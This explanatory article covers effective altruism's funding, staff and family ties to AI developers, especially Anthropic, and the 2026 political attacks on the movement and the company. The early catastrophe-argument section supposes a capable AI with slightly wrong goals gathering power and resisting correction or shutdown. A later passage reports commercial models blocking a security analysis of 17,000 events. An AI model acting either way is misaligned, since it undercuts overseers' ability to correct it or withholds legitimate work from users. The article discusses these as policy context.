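# Effective altruism, fear of AI catastrophe, and government pressure on AI developers

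## What is effective altruism, and how is it tied to AI companies?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and work can do the most good. It developed among philosophers in Oxford who wanted to give more to the world's poorest people, and to give more effectively. Many of its members now also think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or mass death. Some of them fund, advise or work for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

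In 2026, "effective altruism" became an insult in Washington. The Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over how the military may use them, and officials blamed the company's ideology. Whether ideology explains the government's treatment of Anthropic depends in part on what effective altruists believe and how closely they are tied to AI companies.

### Origins and choice of causes

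Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, was influenced by ethicists such as Peter Singer and decided in 2009 to give a large share of his income to charity. That November he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and fellow Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to charities they judge effective. According to Giving What We Can's *Our history*, 64 people joined in the first year. By 2025 the organisation had 10,797 members, who had donated more than $307 million.

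Effective altruists compare causes by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra money would help) and neglectedness (how little others already spend). A disease scores well on all three if it kills many people, a cheap bed net prevents it, and rich donors ignore it.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, gave an early example of effective altruist reasoning in a 2010 guest post for GiveWell, a charity evaluator central to the movement. He had $10,000 to give and was choosing between a group that prevents tuberculosis in adults and one that vaccinates African children. He leaned at first towards the adults, because he thought an adult's death perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, but he later changed his mind. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, calls this way of putting numbers on lives "unbecoming,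 alienating behavior". The reaction is understandable, but anyone choosing between two such charities has to make some comparison of this kind, and a stated number at least gives other people something to dispute.

The same arithmetic led part of the movement away from bed nets and toward longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future, and that a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. In expectation, the grant saves a million lives, far more than any health charity could with the same money. The one-in-a-million figure is the weak point, because nobody can check a small change in the odds of extinction the way researchers can count malaria deaths before and after a delivery of nets. Concern about AI also doesn't depend on longtermism, because if the danger is a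 decade or two away, most of the people at risk are already alive.

Much of the money behind these ideas has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, formed a partnership with GiveWell that became Open Philanthropy, which became fully independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts Open Philanthropy's giving at more than $4 billion, spread across global health, animal rights, AI safety and the EA community itself. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving and said it would do more to help other donors find projects (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

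### The argument for AI catastrophe

Open Philanthropy employed a team to work out whether AI deserved this attention. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls an early summary of the hypotheses the team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Spelled out, and with a fifth claim added to account for the urgency, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers may soon build AI that matches people at most intellectual work.
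2. Such AI could do AI research itself, so the way from human level to far beyond it might take a few years or less.
3. Systems of that kind, running in millions of copies, would transform the economy and hold a great deal of practical power.
4. Nobody has a dependable way to give these systems the goals their makers intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to gather power and resist correction.
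5. Companies and countries are racing, so somebody is likely to deploy such a system before anyone has solved the fourth problem, and people may get no second try.

Each step assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. The overall probability is about 3% if every step has an even chance, and about a third if every step has an 80% chance. People can therefore accept the argument's structure and still differ tenfold about the danger. The second step has also become less speculative since Carlsmith's team took it up. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

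A related worry applies even if AI systems do what they are told. Colleagues of Carlsmith wrote about how a small group of people could use AI to seize power. In that scenario, the company or government that controls the systems is part of the danger.

People who accept the argument draw opposite conclusions from it, and they disagree mostly about the fifth step. If the race will go on regardless, it makes sense to have cautious people inside the leading companies. Open Philanthropy reasoned this way in 2017, when it judged that a leading developer would have far more influence on events than any group that only studied the risks. Anthropic's founders also argued on technical grounds that safety researchers need to experiment on the most capable models, and that getting such models may require building them.

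If the AI race can be stopped, effective altruists who help build AI companies are making it worse, because they add a competitor, lend the industry respectability, and come to depend on it for their own fortunes. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Campaigners such as PauseAI want development halted, but the movement's money has gone both to AI developers and to their opponents. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, a research group that later became one of the industry's sternest opponents. The award came seven months after a much larger one to OpenAI.

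### Money, staff and family

That larger award was the movement's earliest large financial tie to a frontier developer. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit, at $10 million a year for three years. It took no equity but wanted a say in how OpenAI was run. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership, and attributes the grant's unusual size to a willingness to spend heavily on a small chance of a very large effect.

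At the end of the same page, Open Philanthropy discloses that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were then researchers at OpenAI, the grantee. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure counts in Open Philanthropy's favour, but these were close ties between a funder and its grantee.

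The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk, led the round, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. The next round, in 2022, raised $580 million. Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried as the lead investor. He was the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the movement's best-known donor at the time. After FTX collapsed, its $500 million stake in Anthropic sold for $884 million, and Fortune (2025) reports that the proceeds went towards repaying the exchange's customers.

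Three of the movement's biggest donors thus backed Anthropic when it was small. Their money matters much less now. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised by the time of the prospectus. The first two rounds, which also included investors with no link to EA, make up about 0.5% of that. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are reportedly among the largest private investors.

The personal ties have lasted better. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in January 2025, and Carlsmith joined that November to help design Claude's character. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, lists other ties. Ben Mann, a co-founder, wrote a blog post in 2019 explaining why he identified as an effective altruist. Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married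 to MacAskill, all signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer also has ties to effective altruism, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses.

Anthropic also has a formal link to the movement through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with certain powers over the company. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, named three trustees: the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported. It is doubtful how much power this gives the movement. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders will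 largely run the company through a special share, and they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

The largest sums may still be to come, and they would go from Anthropic to causes the movement favours. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their combined stock at about $99 billion before the company's listing, and noted that the prospectus describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Relatively early employees also have an incentive to give, because they receive a three-to-one match on donations of up to half their equity, according to a staff member's comment under a copy of Carlsmith's post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable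 windfall* (2026) put its valuation at $1.5 trillion. Some of the money may well go to malaria and vaccine programmes, which GiveWell still recommends.

Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Dario Amodei said in 2023 that he did not consider himself one, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, which seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term". Critics soon found her 2017 wedding website, on which she and Karnofsky declared themselves "both excited about effective altruism". More recently, she has compared herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology without belonging to the party.

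The EA Forum post accused Anthropic of evasion, which seems fair in the case of the *Wired* remark. But sharing a method, a house and a circle of friends with a movement is different from belonging to it, so "EA ties" is a safer term for the links on record, which involve funding, staff, family or stated belief. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied to the post, calling the company "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large firm but much less so than an actual EA organisation. The employee also pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people associated with EA.

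### How many effective altruists there are

The movement has no membership roll. Its latest survey, the 2024 EA Survey, drew 2,078 respondents, and the surveyors warn that nobody knows how well they represent the whole movement. Respondents were mostly men (68.8%) and mostly white (75%), with an average age of 32. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarian. Forlini (2026) observes in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that this profile makes the movement an easy political target for a Republican administration.

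Fear of AI is far more common than effective altruism. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That is well over 100 million adults, while only about ten thousand people worldwide had taken the movement's best-known pledge. Many AI researchers also report some worry of this kind in surveys. The movement funded much of the early research and shaped much of the current argument, but a person who voices the fear today most likely has no EA ties.

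### What it means to be a target

People on both sides of the 2026 dispute say the government has "targeted" effective altruists or Anthropic. The word covers three kinds of treatment, each of which needs its own evidence.

In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The same month, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort by allies of President Donald Trump to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Such verbal attacks can hurt a reputation, but they don't compel anyone to do anything, and American officials have wide freedom to criticise. They matter legally mainly when a penalty follows, because a court may then read the words as evidence of motive.

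A government can also penalise a company by cancelling its contracts or barring agencies from buying its products. One example is the Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier whose product an enemy might sabotage or subvert. Such a penalty must be authorised by statute, and it leaves a record that a judge can examine.

In an investigation, the state uses its powers to demand documents or testimony from a person, a charity or a network of donors. This is different from an official calling a movement dangerous on television. An investigation can do damage even if it finds nothing.

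### Three explanations of the pressure

According to the belief explanation, officials press a developer with EA ties because they object to the EA outlook itself. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, came close to saying this on Fox News, where he traced EA and the calls for AI safety to a "deep-rooted ideology" that he found "pretty dystopian". If he meant it literally, we would expect officials to target believers who have done nothing to obstruct the government, and to keep up the pressure after a company complies. We would also expect them to leave alone a developer that behaves as Anthropic did but has no EA ties.

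According to the conduct explanation, the government pressures a company for what it does because of its outlook, such as lobbying for regulation or refusing the military certain uses of a model. David Sacks, while serving as Trump's AI czar, complained of Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* traces the complaint to the company's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws and its support for SB 53, a California bill that makes large developers publish their safety protocols. If this explanation is correct, pressure should begin after a particular act and ease when the company relents. A developer with no EA ties that does the same thing should face equal pressure, while one that employs many effective altruists but accepts the government's terms should face little.

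According to the pretext explanation, the outlook is an excuse, and the real reason is commercial rivalry, party politics or a personal quarrel. Forlini describes one version, in which opponents of regulation attack EA to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Signs of pretext would include official reasons that keep changing or do not fit the penalty, and tolerance of the same conduct by a friendlier company.

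Unequal treatment of equal conduct would therefore count against the conduct explanation without deciding between the other two. Deciding between those depends on whether the administration treats believers differently from non-believers, or its friends differently from its opponents. These divisions largely overlap because 70% of the movement leans left. Officials' statements are limited evidence, since an official with a weak legal case has reason to talk about ideology and one with an ideological grudge has reason to talk about contracts. Anthropic is also a difficult test case because it has the densest EA ties of any large developer, lobbied against the administration's policy, and refused the Pentagon's terms, so all three explanations predict trouble for it. Developers that share only one or two of those features are more useful test cases.

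## How did effective altruism become a political accusation?

Effective altruism's first scandal, the collapse of FTX in November 2022, was unrelated to AI policy. It disgraced Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor. A year later, a jury convicted him of what the Gulf Times called "a massive fraud". Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published the same month, said the movement's reputation had already "cratered".

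At that point the charge concerned money and character, and no law or government contract depended on it. But FTX also left critics with an argument they could reuse, that members of the movement trust their own calculations too much and discount outside expertise. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) points out that Bankman-Fried surrounded himself with fellow effective altruists and ignored ordinary norms for judging risky investments.

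### EA-funded staff in Washington

The accusation reached AI policy a few weeks before the verdict, in October 2023, when *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to help him write AI legislation, and each had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a related issue. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

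Critics of the programme in *Politico*'s reporting thought effective altruists were too kind to the AI industry. They feared that if Congress spent its time on distant catastrophes, it would neglect rules that would bind technology companies now. Semafor cites a study by researchers at UCLA and Princeton that supports part of this complaint. The researchers found that many of the AI safety community's proposals amounted to keeping the existing system, in which companies regulated themselves or went unregulated.

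The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation recast *Politico*'s report as a story about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation, although two of the three senators working with Schumer were Republicans.

The facts about money and placements were accurate. But a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets non-profits pay for such fellows, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, announced the fellows publicly, so Lazzaro's word "covertly" is hard to defend. No one had proven that the fellows changed policy in their funder's favour.

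The charge returned in late 2025 with better figures, but still without showing that the fellows had shaped policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced $2.9 million of Horizon's seed money to Open Philanthropy and a further $11.8 million, in 2023, to Good Ventures. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One had worked for Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who later introduced a bill to put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones, a policy many effective altruists support. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. National security hawks also favour such limits, so Banks had other reasons to introduce it.

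Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology. Some of its fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on policies that matter to their funders. His objection holds even if no fellow took instructions, and it applies equally to other foundations that pay for government staff.

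### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, giving little explanation except that it doubted his candour. Investors and commentators soon blamed effective altruism. Semafor found that three of the six directors had "deep ties" to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was then at a think tank it funded. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions. Adam D'Angelo's ties were weaker. He had similar worries about AI and sat on the board of Dustin Moskovitz's software company. Two months before the dismissal, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists.

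Vinod Khosla, the first venture investor in OpenAI, made the accusation most bluntly. His opinion article *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and its "misapplication". Earlier in the week of the firing, according to Semafor, he had dismissed questions about the company's unusual structure with "who freaking cares?" By December he was telling Fortune (2023) that misinformed directors had applied "the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also traced the board's presumed safety fears to the movement. Even Jaan Tallinn, who had given millions to EA-linked groups, concluded that the world should not rely on "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes".

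Later evidence supports little of this. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of witnesses and read more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that the board fired Altman because trust between them had collapsed, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The review alone might not persuade a sceptic, because the firm was working for a committee of the new board, which wanted to move on and later declared full confidence in Altman.

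Sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, heard in the spring of 2026, supports the same conclusion, and it came from people who had wanted Altman removed. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had spent a year gathering material, and the memo was 52 pages long, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

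In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the EA explanation a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies. He says safety played a role only as Altman's motive for trying to remove directors.

EA ties help explain who was on the board. They may also explain why the directors took the matter so seriously, since Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe creation of AI that surpasses people. A director who expects the company's product to be dangerous has an extra reason to want an honest chief executive. But most boards would object to a chief executive they believed was lying to them, whatever they thought about AI.

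The evidence better supports the complaint that the movement is insular. WilmerHale found that the directors acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they did not foresee the upheaval. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, but D'Angelo kept his.

### The fight over SB 1047

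The next contest was over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model to test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. They would also have had to undergo yearly audits and certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm".

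Technology investors now used the label against the bill's supporters. When someone posted a list of EA-affiliated groups that backed it, Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things", as Goldman (2024) reports in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* called one co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, "Effective Altruism-based". It said the group had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy and alleged that its director, Dan Hendrycks, had a conflict of interest. Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of shares in an AI company after such attacks, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that published the supporters' account of the campaign.

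*Politico*'s sources had worried that effective altruists would spare technology companies from regulation, but a year later Tan's side complained that effective altruists were imposing it.

Opponents were right that people with EA ties had a large part in the bill. From the New World, a blog hostile to the bill, argued that the Center for AI Safety had drafted it "in all but name", and even the supporters' account credits the co-sponsors, of which the Center was one, with many of its specifics. The blog's claim that almost everyone relevant outside the movement had opposed the bill is much harder to accept. The other co-sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit whose main interest was a public computing cluster. Hollywood's actors' union and Musk endorsed the bill. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by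 29 to 9. According to Astral Codex Ten, Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

The bill's critics also had objections unrelated to effective altruism. The AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed it. Opponents found its standards vague and thought it wrong to regulate models rather than their uses, because developers can't control what others do with a model once its code is public. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener in a formal letter that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, saying that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

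Anthropic's behaviour was inconsistent with a united movement. In June 2024 Dario Amodei called this kind of regulation premature. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* lists Anthropic among the companies that either lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade groups that did. Anthropic came to favour the bill only after Wiener accepted changes to it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

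### The White House joins in

Until 2025 the people who used the label against AI policy were mostly investors, journalists and activists. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI czar, made the first prominent attacks from inside the US government. In August 2025 he argued against the "doomer" view of AI in a widely discussed post on X (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*), and two months later he criticized a particular company.

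Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, wrote in an essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. On 14 October Sacks quoted Clark's post and replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that a company shapes rules to serve itself and burden its competitors. Whether Anthropic was doing this is a separate question from why Sacks accused it of doing so.

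Sacks's post did not mention effective altruism. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, brought it up when he shared one of Sacks's posts. He argued that the "EA" and AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry at losing influence. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Krishnan also accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

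Krishnan had a point that effective altruists had lost influence. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation and a prominent effective altruist, told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed a coming White House action on AI, according to the Washington Examiner. The Trump administration did not want the movement's advice. Krishnan's claim of an alliance with the left is more doubtful. After the veto of SB 1047, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a year earlier he would have expected the left to refuse an alliance with people like him, and that friendly articles in socialist magazines had surprised him. Any alliance was recent, and the fight over the bill had helped create it.

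These October statements give some support to both the belief and the conduct explanations. A confession of fear provoked Sacks, which suggests that the outlook itself annoyed him, and he had already attacked that outlook in an August post, before SB 53 became law. But his complaint was about lobbying. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly, and it had opposed the administration's proposed ban on state AI laws. Amodei had also likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", as Nolan notes, which would have irritated the White House in any case.

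Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act. He wanted a single federal standard, with thresholds that exempted startups, and compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a statement disputing "inaccurate claims" about the company and stressed that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI should help people and that its harmful uses should be minimized.

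Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture firm had invested in it. Sacks answered by calling Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Musk endorsed Sacks. A year earlier, Musk had supported SB 1047 and Hoffman had been among its influential opponents. If the October quarrel had been about fear of AI, each man should have taken the other's side. Their positions fit their interests better, since Musk owned a competitor of Anthropic, while Hoffman owned a share of Anthropic and gave money to Trump's opponents. That is some evidence of pretext, though it concerns Musk and Hoffman more than Sacks.

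Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. When Bloomberg suggested that his criticism had fuelled federal scrutiny of the company, he replied that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. Gizmodo notes that he wrote the October post from his personal account while serving as a special government employee. In 2025 the attack was verbal, and the government was still an Anthropic customer.

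### The map of funders and the billion-dollar figure

In November 2025 Sacks extended the accusation from one company to a movement. He argued on X that effective altruist billionaires had financed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that caused public distrust of AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies how people talk about technology and has spent years mapping the organisations concerned with AI catastrophe.

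Weiss-Blatt openly opposes the people she maps. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she accuses a documentary of treating baseless claims as equal to expert opinion. Her map covers hundreds of entities, from university laboratories to campaign groups and blogs. She estimates that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have together given more than $1 billion to study or reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy is "by far" the largest of these donors.

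The total is plausible but hard to confirm. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, at $336 million. That is about a third of a billion dollars. The rest would have to come from the foundation's policy grants and from other donors, and the total depends on which grants one includes. A broad count could include the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, even though that grant would not count as propaganda against AI.

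Even if the total is right, Sacks's use of it is misleading, because he treated all of it as a publicity budget when money to study or reduce a risk also funds technical research. The EA funding documented for Horizon and the Center for AI Safety, the two groups at the centre of the disputes over staff and SB 1047, comes to about $25 million, or 2.5% of a billion. The total also covers only one side's spending. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2022 alone, according to Lazzaro. Qureshi, introducing an interview with a leader of Encode, says opponents of AI regulation have $125 million behind them. Bankman-Fried, whom Sacks named among the backers, had run out of money three years earlier.

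The funding also does not explain the public mood. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the donors pay to study. A gap between two countries' polls can have many causes. Adelstein also objected to the form of the argument, because a risk is no less serious when some of the people who believe in it are rich. Sacks faced the same kind of argument about his own financial interests. At the end of November *The New York Times* reported on conflicts between his business interests and his government post. According to Gizmodo, he accused the paper of having an agenda, and other technology investors rushed to defend him. By April 2026 Sacks had left the White House and started his own political fund, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

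Open Philanthropy answered that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", a view it said leaders of both parties held. It described its grants as "thoughtful nonpartisan work". It did not address the best-supported part of Weiss-Blatt's case, which is how much of the field depends on one foundation. Open Philanthropy helped fund Toner's think tank, Horizon's fellows and a co-sponsor of SB 1047. A funder of that size can influence a field without giving orders, because grantees may avoid work that would displease it.

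Weiss-Blatt's evidence shows that the network shares donors and language, but not that the whole network is "top down", as she claims. Central direction would require instructions, or at least grantees who reliably acted together. They did not act together on SB 1047, which groups funded by Tallinn supported while Anthropic, whose first large funding round he had led, was asking Wiener to change it. The coalition for later state laws also extended well beyond the donors' circle. Qureshi lists family-first conservatives and bereaved mothers among Encode's allies on SB 53 and similar bills.

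## Are warnings of AI catastrophe a way to shut out competitors?

David Sacks gave the government a respectable reason to resist Anthropic when he accused the company of regulatory capture in October 2025. Officials who push back are defending competition if Anthropic's warnings are a scheme to burden smaller rivals, but they largely lose that justification if the warnings are sincere and the rules Anthropic wants would spare small firms.

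*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of the theory that AI companies warn of catastrophe out of self-interest. Some people think the warnings are advertising, since a product capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Others think talk of extinction distracts the public from plagiarism and water use. The most popular version, which also has the strongest economic argument, is regulatory capture, in which companies seek regulation that shuts out competitors.

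### How a safety rule can protect a large company

Much of the cost of obeying a safety rule has little to do with a company's size. Large and small developers alike have to write a safety plan, pay outside evaluators, report incidents and hire lawyers. Suppose this costs $20 million a year, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue for three imaginary developers.

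| Annual revenue | Everyone must comply | Firms under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Without an exemption, the rule costs the smallest firm 500 times as large a share of its revenue as it costs the largest. If each firm's profit before the rule is a tenth of its revenue, the smallest goes from a $10 million profit to a $10 million loss, while the largest loses 0.4% of its profit.

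The exemption spares the smallest firms, but a growing firm's costs jump when it crosses the threshold. A company whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million gains $20 million in sales and takes on $20 million in costs. The relative burden is therefore heaviest for mid-sized challengers, which are the most likely to threaten the leaders.

An exemption by computing power depends on the model rather than the firm. If the rule covers only models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the $100 million company pays nothing while it builds smaller ones, but pays the full 20% once it attempts a frontier model. Used alone, a computing threshold therefore exempts small firms only until they try to compete with large ones.

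Waiting for a licence can cost a startup more than the paperwork does. If a regulator takes three months to approve a model, a startup that spends $80 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses $240 million, twelve times the compliance cost in the example. An established company can keep selling its previous model during the wait.

A company that describes the dangers of AI can also influence which ones developers must test for. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research, all of which Anthropic already studies. A law built around a large developer's existing tests costs that developer little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, finds that modest state bills that mirror industry practice have passed, while the most demanding ones have failed.

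Users could also lose out if rules eliminated open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* describes a company's security investigation in which commercial frontier models blocked the analysis of more than 17,000 events. An open-weight model running on the company's own machines completed the analysis in hours.

Anthropic's published proposals avoid the worst of these effects. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) suggests a cut-off of around $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The company's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 raised the revenue figure to $500 million, which exempts more firms, and combined the financial tests with the 10²⁵ computing threshold. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine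 a startup meeting that threshold", but the magazine responded that a handful of promising startups could, given the billions of dollars it now takes to build a competitive model.

For a startup that spends $1 billion a year on research, though, $20 million is 2% of the research budget. The price of computing shuts out far more would-be competitors than a bill that size would. The regulatory capture argument is much stronger against licences and approval queues than against the rules Anthropic had mostly been promoting, which required reporting and testing but included exemptions.

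### The "DMV for AI"

The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker relayed a second-hand report that Dario Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the supposed remark "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

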